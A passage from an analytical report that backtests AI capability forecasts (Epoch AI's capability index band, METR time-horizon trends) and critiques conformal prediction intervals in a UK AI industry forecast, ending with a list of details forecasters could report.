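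The paper's 95% confidence interval for the slope is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. Over three years, that range alone would put the forecast between about 4.1 and 4.8, or roughly 185 to 200 ECI points. But this is not a prediction interval, and it leaves out a possible change in the trend. In the same paper's model with a break in April 2024, the estimated slope is 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 after it. Both values lie outside the confidence interval for the single slope.

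The paper's extrapolation from September 2024 fell slightly short. The starting date was deliberately difficult, since reasoning models were just arriving. This makes the extrapolation a useful stress test, but a single starting date can't show how often such forecasts fail.

### A trend that was too slow eight times

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, ran a similar check on METR's time horizons. They fitted a trend to frontier models released before February 2025, when coding agents began to spread. All eight later frontier models had longer horizons than the trend predicted. The median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6, or about 1.8 doublings.

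All eight forecasts extend the same line from the same date, so their errors are not independent. If the series were a random walk with a known drift and symmetric steps, the probability of eight positive errors in a row would be g(8) = C(16, 8)/4⁸, or about 20%. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, it would be 1 in 256. The eight errors are therefore much weaker evidence of a change in trend than eight independent errors would be. Still, the old line was too low every time for anyone who used it to plan.

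Malo and colleagues also fitted a trend to models released since 2023, with a doubling time of 129 days. It reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours) around September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. They obtained the range by resampling the AI models and refitting the line, so it includes uncertainty about the trend but not uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. They call the result an extrapolation.

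A backtest of this newer method would repeat the check from many past dates and count how often the ranges contained the actual crossing date. The February 2025 check covers only one date and reports the size of the errors, not whether a range contained the actual date.

### New releases and Epoch AI's band

Epoch AI's 90% band for the next reasoning record uses data up to 1 September 2026, so it can now be tested against the new frontier models released later that month. According to Malo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both came out in September.

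Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. Epoch AI's band runs from 161.99 to 170.83 on 3 September and from 162.74 to 171.79 on 24 September, so 166 is inside it on any date that month.

That score needs adjusting because Epoch AI's refit raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about a point. If GPT-6 Astra's score shifted by the same amount, it would be about 165 on the old scale, still well inside the band and close to the central trend of 165.3 to 166.1.

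The result is less clear for Claude Fable 5.1, to which Lee gives a score of 164. If it came out before GPT-6 Astra, it was the next record, and the band was a forecast of its score. Epoch AI's band would still have contained that score in September, even after subtracting a point. But the lower end of the narrower 80% conformal interval, based on the fixed line, rises from 163.0 on 3 September to 164.1 at the end of the month. A score of 164 would therefore be a hit for most of September, while 163 would be at or below the lower end throughout. Rounding and revisions to the index could decide whether this forecast counts as a hit.

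In the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, tying with Claude Fable 5.1. Fable's score had therefore risen about two points since Lee's comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, so both were above 166. Even a score of 168 for GPT-6 Astra would have been inside the September band, although the analyst would need to convert it to the September scale before checking. If Gemini 4 Argon was released after the two leaders, it set no record, so its score doesn't test the band.

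Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models topped the index by November. That month, Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian version of the index, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models, according to Barry (2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). For a backtest, however, someone has to keep the old index running or recalculate the old forecasts on the new scale.

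The September releases fell inside the band, but this is weak evidence of its coverage. A release is only 1.125 times as likely to fall inside with 90% coverage as with 80% coverage (0.9/0.8). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also came out in the same month and were tested on many of the same benchmarks, so their results are not independent.

### Conformal intervals for the UK AI industry

Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath (2026), in *Code, Capital, and Clusters*, use conformal prediction to put 95% intervals on forecasts of the UK AI industry for 2025 to 2030. Their data are the annual numbers of AI companies and universities from 2000 to 2024. They chose conformal prediction for its coverage guarantee, which does not depend on strict distributional assumptions.

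The paper does not state how many calibration errors it used, but the length of the series limits the number. A finite 95% interval based on absolute errors needs at least 19. For a forecast six years ahead, 25 annual values can supply at most 19 errors, from forecasts made in 2000 to 2018, and the 2000 forecast would have to extrapolate from a single observation. If the forecaster needs ten years of data before its first forecast, only ten errors remain, and the highest coverage with a finite interval is 10/11, or about 91%.

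Most of those errors overlap. The 25 years contain at most four six-year periods without overlap, and four errors support 80% coverage at best.

Ashraf and colleagues also used the data from 2020 to 2024 to tune four forecasting models and select the best one for each series. If the calibration errors came from those same years, there were at most five one-year errors, enough for 83% coverage, and selection had probably made them too small. Those years could not supply a six-year error, because the outcome of a six-year forecast made at the end of 2019 would not arrive until 2025. Whichever errors they used, the conformal proof supports the 95% label for 2030 only if at least 19 six-year errors were exchangeable with the error of the 2030 forecast. Such exchangeability is hard to believe for an industry that first grew exponentially and then slowed.

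The forecasts for 2030 have other problems that an analyst can spot before any outcomes arrive:

| Quantity in 2030 | Forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total entities ever registered | 4,651 | 4,323 to 4,979 |
| Active entities | 4,410 | 3,672 to 5,149 |
| Dissolved during the year | 316 | 226 to 407 |
| Annual dissolution rate | 2.21% | −0.17% to 4.60% |

The lower limit for the dissolution rate is negative, which is impossible. The lower limit for total entities is below the 4,392 already in the dataset, and a cumulative total can fall only if someone revises the data. Without such a revision, raising the limits to 0 and 4,392 would lose no coverage.

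The upper limit for total entities is more worrying. It allows 587 new registrations in six years, or about 98 a year. The dataset has 219 for 2024. If registrations continued at half that pace, the total would exceed the upper limit by 2030.

The forecasts also contradict one another. The forecasts of 316 dissolutions and 4,410 active entities imply a dissolution rate of 7.2%, but the rate itself was forecast at 2.21%, with an upper limit of 4.60%. Ashraf and colleagues forecast each series separately, so the results did not have to agree. The intervals could all hold at once only if dissolutions were near the bottom of their range and active entities near the top.

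The study also forecasts the size of an industry. Epoch AI, Pimpale and colleagues, the Rosetta Stone paper, and Malo and colleagues do forecast AI capability, but none of them uses conformal prediction to calibrate its ranges. So none of these five forecasts directly tests conformal intervals on the ECI, time horizons or training compute.

### What a forecaster should report

Many of these problems would be easier to see if forecasters published a few more details with each interval:

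- The exact target, including the version of the index that will decide the outcome.
- The date of the data, and the date on which the forecaster fixed the method.
- The number of calibration errors at the forecast's own horizon, and how many come from periods that don't overlap.
- The nominal coverage, and the assumption about the errors that supports it.
- Every earlier interval from the same method, including infinite ones, with its width, outcome and interval score.
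- The number of misses below and above, with a confidence interval for the true coverage.
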